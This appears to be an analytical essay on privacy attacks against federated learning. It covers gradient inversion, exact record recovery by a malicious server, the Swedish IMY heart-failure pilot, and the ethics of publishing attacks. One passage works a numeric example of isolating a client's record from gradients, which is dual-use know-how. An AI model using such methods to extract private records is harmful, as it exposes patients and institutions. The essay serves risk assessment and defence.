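In their review *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (USENIX Security 2025), Du, Hu and colleagues described gradient inversion as "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They attacked nine image models throughout 100 rounds of training and found that reconstruction worked mainly in the early rounds. With one model, the recovered images were useless after about round 15. Even good reconstructions could miss important details, such as the time on a clock whose outline was clear.

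Some simple changes to the updates also helped. In one test, a client could stop the attacks by rounding each number in its update to two bits, which reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 5%. Capping the update made almost no difference to these attacks and none to the client attack by Shrikanth and colleagues.

The finding about early rounds is more reassuring about phones than about hospitals. A phone that joins once, late in training, may avoid the vulnerable early rounds. A hospital usually takes part from the start and trains on the same records repeatedly, so a curious server has many chances to recover them and needs to succeed in only one round.

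In *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, another review presented at the same conference, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) called these attacks one of the most critical threats to federated learning. But according to Valadi and colleagues, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues also found that modern attacks still use the same basic search as the first ones and differ mainly in what they assume about the attacker. Guo and colleagues reached a similar view by sorting the attacks by what they require. Attacks that needed nothing extra performed poorly. Those that used an image generator depended on things such as a suitable trained generator or additional data. Attacks by a malicious server worked well, but Guo and colleagues thought clients could easily detect the changes to the model.

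Valadi and colleagues gave their attacker nearly every advantage. In most tests the client trained on a single image for a single step, the attacker knew what the image showed, and the researchers chose images that seemed easy to reconstruct. Of the five modern image classifiers they tested on full-sized pictures, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. The attack also failed against all three object-detection models when clients trained in the usual way.

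Small design choices strongly affected whether the attack worked. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-18, an older network, that had the same depth and width. One rescaled the values before each main calculation and the other did so afterwards. The attack recovered recognisable images only from the first. An operator therefore cannot judge the risk from a model's size or age.

In another experiment, Valadi and colleagues started the search from the true image mixed with noise. The attack recovered the image from the vulnerable models however much noise they added, but with the resistant models the result was only about as good as the starting point. They take this as a sign that the resistant models' gradients do not contain enough usable information, so a better search would not help much.

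The researchers attacked only one target in each setting. They chose the full-sized picture because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, which may have made the other classifiers look safer than they are. They also excluded malicious servers and attackers who had learned in advance what the client's pictures tend to look like. They warn that common medical-imaging systems use small networks and low-resolution pictures, much like the set-ups they found vulnerable. The researchers state these limits openly, but five of the seven work at Scaleout, so independent tests would be useful.

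### A contrary result on medical images

Fan, Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (USENIX Security 2025). They also studied a server that follows the protocol, but they argue that earlier attacks failed because the search was poor, not because the information was missing.

If many different images produced the same gradient, even a perfect search could settle on the wrong one. Fan and colleagues tested whether this explains failed reconstructions by measuring, on a small network, how far the gradient of one was from the client's. The distance was about 0.15 to 0.2, while the true image stayed below 0.1 even with visible noise added. The search had therefore found a poor fit to the gradient, not a different image that matched it. They add that a model usually has many more parameters than an image has pixels, so the gradient supplies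 more equations than there are unknowns.

Fan and colleagues' own attack, FedLeak, tries to match only the most significant half of the numbers in the gradient. It also looks slightly ahead before each step, which makes it less likely to overshoot. To choose realistic conditions, they reviewed published studies and industrial software. They used batches of 16 to 64 images, partly trained models, and up to 12 local steps. They attacked at intervals until round 10,000.

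They scored the results mainly by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are more alike. If the brightness of a pixel runs from 0 to 1, the typical error is

r = 10^(−PSNR/20)

A PSNR of 20 means a typical error of 10% of the full range. On photographs of skin lesions, with batches of 64, FedLeak reached 22.16, an error of about 8%, while an earlier attack with extra knowledge of the data reached 11.47, an error of about 27%. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue, with batches of 16, FedLeak's error was about 12% after one local step and 21% after twelve. More local training made the attack harder, as the reviews found, but did not stop it.

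Pixel errors can be misleading, because images of the same kind of tissue may look alike even when they come from different patients. Fan and colleagues therefore asked three volunteers whether the reconstructions showed largely the same content as the originals. The volunteers said yes for 20.4% of the tissue images, compared with 0.35% for the earlier attack. At that rate, an attacker would recover about 40 of a hospital's 200 images. Those images would not necessarily identify anyone, but the hospital had relied on them staying on its own computers.

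This is hard to reconcile fully with the results of Valadi and colleagues. Both groups attacked a vision transformer, a common type of image model. Valadi and colleagues recovered almost nothing from a single picture, whereas Fan and colleagues had an average error of about 17% in batches of 32. The pictures and training conditions differed, and Valadi and colleagues built on the older search method of Geiping and colleagues. *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since presented another attack, designed to depend less on the search's starting point. Running FedLeak on the models that resisted would show whether they are safe or only withstood a weaker attack. Until someone makes such comparisons, a hospital should not treat the failures on everyday photographs as evidence about its scans.

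### Exact recovery of tables and text

Many hospitals and banks train models on tabular data, and we can learn little from tests on images about how well an attack would work on tables. Grosse and colleagues found that datasets used in practice often have fewer features than those in security research. An attack on small tables may therefore matter more than one on high-resolution photographs.

An attacker can usually see whether a reconstructed photograph is right, but a wrong row of ages and incomes looks much like a correct one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that solves this problem for a malicious server.

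The attack builds on the method of recovering a single record by dividing one of its gradients by another. The server chooses the point at which each unit in the first layer switches on. If one unit is on for two records and another is on for only one of them, the difference between the two units' gradients comes from a single record.

Suppose the records are (2, 5) and (4, 1), the rates d at which the error changes are 0.5 and 0.25, and the client adds the gradients. For the unit that is on for both records, the client sends weight gradients of (2, 2.75) and a bias gradient of 0.75. For the unit that is on only for the second record, it sends (1, 0.25) and 0.25. Subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's gives (1, 2.5) and 0.5, and dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (2, 5), the first record. For this to work, the server must set the later layers so that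 it can correct for any difference in how strongly the two units affect the output.

In practice, an attacker who controls the server does not know where to place the switching points. The attacker starts with a range wide enough to include every record, divides it into slices, and discards the empty ones. In the next round, the attacker divides the remaining slices further and changes some of the model's weights. An algebraic test then shows whether each remaining slice contains a single record. If so, the attacker can be confident that the reconstruction is correct.

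Within 11 rounds, the attack exactly recovered all 2,048 of a client's records, which came from a US census survey. The older attack from *Cutting Through Privacy* needed 20 rounds under the most favourable settings. After four rounds, it had recovered almost 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker had no way to tell them apart.

The attack works only if the network is fairly simple, as networks for tabular data often are, and the client trains whatever model it receives. Diana and colleagues leave systematic testing against privacy defences to future work. Their result shows that tabular data is not inherently safer than images, but not that a well-protected hospital is in danger.

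The client attack by Shrikanth et al. works without a malicious participant changing the model. Shrikanth et al. found that recovery stayed the same across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates, although Du et al. and Guo et al. recommend more local training as protection. In one test, repeating the search after subtracting the sentences already found raised the number recovered from 51 to 100 out of 128.

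Diana and colleagues isolate records by algebra, and Shrikanth and colleagues build sentences word by word and check them. Neither attack relies mainly on the search that Valadi and colleagues studied, so the failures on modern image models are a poor guide to what attackers can do with other kinds of data. Added noise, which stopped the client attack, is a more promising defense.

### Whether clients would notice

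A malicious server has to send its clients an altered model, which gives them a chance to detect the attack. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes software that examines a model's parameters for suspicious patterns before the client starts training. It concludes that these attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems if clients use suitable detection.

The attack by Diana and colleagues should be easy to spot, because it gives every unit in the first layer the same weights. A hospital could check for this in seconds, but it would have to do so before training, because it cannot take back an update it has sent. The operator could also look for a less obvious version that passes the check.

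On phones, the company that runs the server often also writes the software that would do the checking, so a dishonest company could leave out the detector or ignore its warnings. Detection therefore works best for institutions that run their own software and for honest companies worried about a dishonest employee. It cannot reveal a server that leaves the model unchanged and inverts the gradients later, as in the tests by Fan and colleagues.

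### Published methods and easier crimes

Attackers often exploit software flaws within a day of disclosure, as the Rapid7 finding showed, but the same shouldn't be expected of every attack on federated learning. A flaw in a web server may expose thousands of machines to anyone with an internet connection, while a gradient-inversion method requires access to gradients.

Access can also make the published method unnecessary. Grosse and colleagues mention the criticism that real attacks on AI do not currently need to be as complex as academic ones. A thief who wants medical records may do better with a stolen password, and an operator who controls the software on people's phones could make it upload their data directly. Publication therefore creates the most risk when attackers have the right access but no easier way to use it.

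| Attacker | Access they already have | What stands in their way | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal outside a phone federation | Usually none | Controlling thousands of phones | Stealing passwords or money from hijacked phones |
| Dishonest bank or hospital | Its own client and every shared model | A method that works, and fear of discovery | Few that reach other members' data |
| Operator that controls the clients' software | Updates and the software itself | Auditors, the law and its reputation | Making the software upload the data |
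| Operator for clients that run their own software | Updates, unless cryptography hides them | A method that works on their model | Few, unless clients share data in other ways |

The dishonest member and the operator who doesn't control the clients' software are the clearest examples of people who could use a published attack but might not have invented it. Far fewer people are in these positions than can download a paper, but each may be able to reach exceptionally sensitive data, and their victims may never find out.

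An attack by one curious client is much closer to something a real person could do than a poisoning attack that assumes control of a quarter of all phones, though the poisoning attack may sound more alarming. Publication therefore matters more for a method that lets a hospital read its partners' notes than for one that degrades a phone keyboard.

### What AI agents change

AI agents can write, run and repair code, so attackers may need less skill to use a published method. Shrikanth and colleagues disclose that they used language models and coding agents to debug their programs, run minor tests and get experiments working on graphics processors. Someone with a paper but little programming experience might otherwise get stuck on these tasks.

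Attacks on federated learning suit this sort of help because an attacker can practise without involving a real federation. The attacker simulates a few clients with public data, and the agent revises the code until it recovers records the attacker already knows. The checks in the two 2026 attacks could then help confirm whether the method had worked on the real target.

An attempt to rebuild an attack may still fail, as may have happened when Shrikanth and colleagues wrote their own version of SOMP. An agent could try more variants than a person, but it might also produce a program that runs without errors and recovers nothing. A programmer who understands the method is more likely to see why.

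Agents help most with attacks where programming was the main obstacle. Suppose an attacker needs $2.5 million worth of phones and $1 million worth of engineering to poison a keyboard model. If agents cut the engineering cost by 90%, the total falls by about a quarter, from $3.5 million to $2.6 million. But a dishonest hospital that wants to read its partners' notes already belongs to the federation, so its only expense is engineering. If that would have cost $100,000, the same 90% cut brings its total down to $10,000. The engineering figures in both examples are invented.

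The case for publishing a detailed paper but withholding the code is weaker if an AI agent can rebuild the code in an afternoon. Keeping the code private then delays attackers only briefly, and it makes fair comparisons harder. An author who wants to slow attackers down may have to leave out part of the method, which would also make the paper less useful to people working on a defence.

Before deciding whether to release the code, the author could give an AI agent the draft paper without it, ask the agent to reproduce the attack on simulated clients, and record how often it succeeds and how much help it needs. If the agent succeeds easily, withholding the code offers little protection. If it fails repeatedly, delaying the code's release may hold off attackers for a while, although a later agent might succeed. The author could also use this test to compare drafts with different amounts of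 detail.

Agents could also help defenders. A small hospital could ask one to rebuild a published attack and run it against the hospital's own settings, without sending anything to an outside service. Small hospitals would be among the defenders who gain most, because they might not have had anyone who could run the test before. But to fix a leak, the hospital would have to persuade its partners to add noise and accept a less accurate model, while a dishonest partner could use the same attack without anyone's agreement.

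## Whether the warnings inform or mislead

The argument from awareness works only if a published attack reaches the people who rely on federated learning and gives them a more accurate idea of the risk. Patients and hospital managers rarely read security papers, so they depend on regulators and engineers to pass the warning on. Those who pass it on can easily leave out the conditions under which the attack works.

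The US and British governments have tried to pass these warnings on carefully. Their joint series of articles on federated learning, which includes the NIST post discussed earlier, explains which defences suit which attacks. An organisation that follows this advice will at least not assume that encrypting its updates also makes the finished model safe. But a hospital cannot learn from general guidance how likely an attack is to succeed against its own model, and a Swedish project shows how much can depend on that likelihood.

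### The Swedish heart-failure project

In 2022 two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, were planning to train a model together to estimate how likely a heart-failure patient was to be readmitted within 30 days of leaving hospital. The providers chose federated learning because they did not want to give each other access to their patients' records.

Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, picked the project for its first regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator advises developers on how the law applies to something new. About 15 people from IMY, the two providers and AI Sweden took part, mostly in workshops between September and December. IMY published its final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the following March. The providers tested their system without real personal data, so the pilot put no patient at risk.

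IMY thought each provider probably had a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. The harder question was whether combining the results would disclose one provider's data to the other. The providers told IMY that it might, and the report describes two kinds of attack.

The first, membership inference, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker runs records of its own patients and invented records through the shared model, then trains a second model to tell the two apart by the shared model's responses. It then tests other records and rules out its own patients. Everyone in the training data had heart failure, so a correct match to a known person would reveal that person's diagnosis.

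In the second, model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the records. In IMY's brief account, the attacker adjusts an invented record until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then concludes that the record was probably in the training data.

Either attack requires only the finished model and the attacker's own training data, which both providers would have had. The providers thought an attacker would also need specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks, and might still fail. In its English summary, IMY called obtaining the other party's data "possible, albeit cumbersome". It concluded that the training could amount to disclosing personal data, but added that this might not be true of other forms of federated learning.

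The account of model inversion makes the attack sound more reliable than it is. Suppose a model adds 0.05 for each year of a patient's age and 0.1 for each day in hospital, subtracts 6, and converts the score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A 100-year-old who spent 60 days in hospital gets a score of 5 and a probability of 99.3%, whether or not any such patient exists. A high prediction shows which characteristics the model associates with risk, but it doesn't show who was in the training data. Membership inference is the more convincing threat.

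A federation of two is also more exposed than a larger one. If the server takes a simple average of the two sets of parameters, each provider can double the average and subtract its own parameters to get the other's. For example, if Region Halland sent 0.2 for one parameter and got back 0.5, Sahlgrenska must have sent 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Each provider can therefore see as much as a server that reads individual updates, even if encryption hides those updates from the server.

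### Did the warning end the project?

Valadi and colleagues use the case to show what can be lost when a risk is poorly understood. They say IMY found that gradient inversion might expose sensitive information, and that "as a result, the project was not extended", despite its clear potential to improve care.

Valadi and colleagues cite only IMY's report for the claim that the project stopped because of the warning, but the report does not say this. It says the partners found the guidance valuable and expected to use it in their further work on AI in healthcare. AI Sweden's *Regulatory Pilot Testbed*, a page about the pilot, does not mention the project ending either. Valadi and colleagues may have inside knowledge, since one of them works at AI Sweden, but the public documents do not settle why the project stopped, or whether it did.

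The report shows how the warning could have stopped the project. Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret, even between two public healthcare providers, unless a legal exception applies. IMY did not examine whether one did. If the partners gave up, it may have been because they had no clear legal permission for even an unlikely disclosure. In that case, better evidence that the attack was difficult might not have helped them.

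Valadi and colleagues also test a different attack from the two in the report. They study gradient inversion, in which a server reconstructs images from updates, whereas IMY was worried about a partner that studies the finished model, which was trained on tabular data. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that the project used tabular data and that their conclusions may not carry over. IMY's concern would remain even if gradient inversion never worked on modern image models.

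Work on predicting readmissions continued anyway. Halmstad University's *AI model identifies heart failure patients at risk* (2025) describes a new model that builds on the university's earlier work with Region Halland. The only possible loss was the chance to train with Sahlgrenska, and nobody knows how much that would have improved the predictions, because the pilot used no real patient data.

### A proper precaution or a lost opportunity

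IMY's caution is easy to defend because the patients had not agreed to let another provider learn their diagnoses, and a leak could not be undone. The providers raised the risk before using any real records, when a warning is most useful. They could do so because researchers had published the attacks, so the case supports the argument from awareness even if the warning also had drawbacks.

On the other hand, IMY based its conclusion on a description of the attacks, not a test. The report answers some of the questions that a hospital would need to ask, but not the ones about how large the risk is:

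| Question | Answer in IMY's report |
|---|---|
| Who could attack? | The other healthcare provider |
| What would they need? | The finished model, their own data, specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks |
| How often would they succeed? | Not measured |
| What would reduce the risk? | A simpler model, less training, security measures or differential privacy, none of them tested |

A reader could reasonably take this warning as a reason to run tests or as a reason to give up. Heart-failure patients also have an interest in better predictions, and they are worse off if a hospital abandons a useful model because of a risk nobody has measured.

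I think IMY was right to issue the warning, but that stopping there would have been a mistake. The partners apparently went further, since both providers later supplied use cases for LeakPro, the testing tool described earlier.

The pilot did less for the patients' right to know, because IMY and its partners left out the question of how to inform them. The report is public, but a heart-failure patient in Halland would have had to look for it.

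### The 2026 inquiry and later trials

In June 2025 the Swedish government appointed an inquiry, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, into technologies that let public bodies share data while protecting privacy. The inquiry delivered its report, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (SOU 2026:44), a year later.

The inquiry surveyed 38 public bodies, and only two of the 23 that replied had used federated learning. Respondents said the main obstacles to using privacy technologies were technical complexity and their own lack of knowledge, and some were unsure whether the law allowed these technologies. The inquiry reports that people often ask whether a model can remember personal data, usually with membership inference or model inversion in mind. Swedish officials had thus heard of the attacks without receiving guidance on how to judge them.

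According to the inquiry, there are no general guidelines for testing whether someone could identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Organisations may therefore add more protection than they need, which makes the data less useful, or decide not to share at all. A study for the inquiry estimated that better data sharing that depends on privacy technologies could be worth 10 to 40 billion kronor a year. That figure covers the whole public sector and several technologies, so it is a poor guide to what abandoning one hospital project would cost.

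In one existing test, a reasonably competent person without specialist skills tries to identify people using publicly available information. A federation could pass this test and still be vulnerable to one of its partners, which has the model, its own patients' records and perhaps a specialist on staff. A test based on the wrong attacker can give false reassurance, just as an attack demonstrated under unusual conditions can cause needless alarm.

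The inquiry also noted that the partners in the heart-failure pilot had not combined federated learning with any other protection, and that doing so might have changed IMY's conclusion. It did not say that the project was halted, and added that there is usually no information on whether organisations keep using a technology after a pilot.

In 2022, Norway's privacy authority reviewed a similar plan for banks to train a shared model to detect money laundering. The banks would take turns training it, with a check for leaks after each turn. The authority concluded that the risk of anyone recovering personal data was low but hard to assess. That is more useful to a bank than a warning that disclosure "cannot be ruled out", because the bank learns roughly how large the risk is and that the estimate is uncertain.

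Valadi and colleagues cite the inquiry as a sign that Swedish regulators now see federated learning more favourably. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the government had asked the inquiry for ways to promote such technologies, and the inquiry's proposals are not law. The proposals include guidance on judging the risk of identification and a trial of differential privacy in healthcare.

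Three months after IMY's report, Brännvall, Linge and Östman (2023) responded with *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, which tested added protections on standard textbook models. The results were promising for homomorphic encryption, which lets a server combine updates without decrypting them, but inconclusive for differential privacy. Encrypting the updates does not address IMY's main concern, because a partner still receives the finished model. Differential privacy does address it, so the inconclusive results are more relevant to IMY's report.

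*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which used Swedish health records from 660,427 people to predict heart attacks and heart failure. The records were divided among four clients that represented Swedish counties. With encryption, the federated models predicted about as well as models trained on all the data in one place. Added noise made predictions worse, particularly for the simpler of the two models.

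That simpler model had only 11 parameters and the other had 66, so neither had much room to memorise individual patients. A hospital that can manage with such a small model may already have followed IMY's suggestion to limit complexity. However, the trial did not face the legal problem IMY had identified. Sharma and colleagues gave the clients anonymised data from national registers, so no hospital risked disclosing its own records to another.

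### Why practitioners do not act

In companies, the more common problem may be that people hear about attacks and do nothing. In *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (2023), Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why industry rarely defends its models against the attacks that researchers study. The three main barriers were that employers gave staff little motivation or training to deal with such attacks, staff could not judge the risk to their own systems, and organisations put other goals first.

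Another attack paper can help with the first barrier by giving an engineer something to show a manager. It helps with the second only if the engineer can tell whether the attack applies to the company's system. It does little about the third, because a team with a deadline will probably not delay its product for a threat nobody can quantify. The study covers machine learning in general, and 21 interviews cannot show how common each barrier is.

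Swedish officials and these engineers lacked much the same information. Without knowing how large a risk is, a public body may refuse to share data, while a company under pressure to deliver may carry on as before. Researchers who want to correct both mistakes need to say more than that an attack exists.

### Stating when an attack works

Authors who justify publication on the grounds that it raises awareness have a duty to state the conditions under which their attack works. A hospital, for example, needs to know who could carry out the attack, what access and knowledge they would need, which kinds of model and data the authors tested, and which defences stopped it. The abstract should include these details too, because an official or journalist may read nothing else.

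Success rates need particular care. Suppose a membership attack correctly flags 20% of the people whose records were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If researchers test it on 100 people of each kind, it flags 21 people and is right about 20 of them, or 95%. Now suppose a dishonest hospital tries it on 10,000 local residents, 200 of whom were in the training data. It flags 40 of them correctly but also flags 98 of the other 9,800, so only 29% of its accusations are right. Both percentages describe the same attack, but the second is much closer to what a hospital needs to know. (A patient whom the attack wrongly labels as having heart failure may still suffer for it.)

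The duty also applies to papers that reassure readers. Valadi and colleagues say in their abstract that reconstructing images appears improbable in modern systems, but their warning that this may not hold for medical imaging appears only in the limitations section. Since their introduction uses a hospital project to show why the research matters, readers at hospitals are among those most likely to be misled by the abstract.

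Stating the conditions precisely also helps attackers see which federations to target. But an attacker can learn this by trying the attack on simulated clients, while a hospital manager deciding whether to join a federation probably won't run any experiments.

### Should attacks have to be practical?

USENIX Security asks authors for a threat model that covers how general and how practical their attack is. In federated learning, this requirement should discourage authors from assuming that an attacker controls a quarter of all phones without explaining how the attacker would gain that control. It also gives reviewers a reason to object when authors claim more in a title than their experiments support. An ethics appendix cannot replace the threat model, because authors can weigh harms and benefits at length without making clear when the attack works.

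The objection is that attacks that are impractical now may become practical. If reviewers reject them, researchers will stop looking for them, and defenders will lose years of preparation, as might have happened with fake clients. The rule could also tempt authors to exaggerate how practical their attacks are, which would make the warnings less accurate.

This is a good objection to rejecting papers about impractical attacks, but not to making authors describe how practical their attacks are. A paper can say that an attack currently needs an unrealistic number of clients and still explain why the weakness matters. Reviewers would judge whether the description was accurate, and could accept a paper about a remote danger if it taught defenders something new.

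Authors could also say which of an attack's requirements are likely to last. In the Swedish pilot, an attacker needed the finished model and its own patients' data, and any partner in a similar federation will have both. By 2022 estimates, the attacker also needed specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks' work, but AI agents can now do much of that work. A hospital that joined a federation because an attack would be cumbersome should check whether that is still true.
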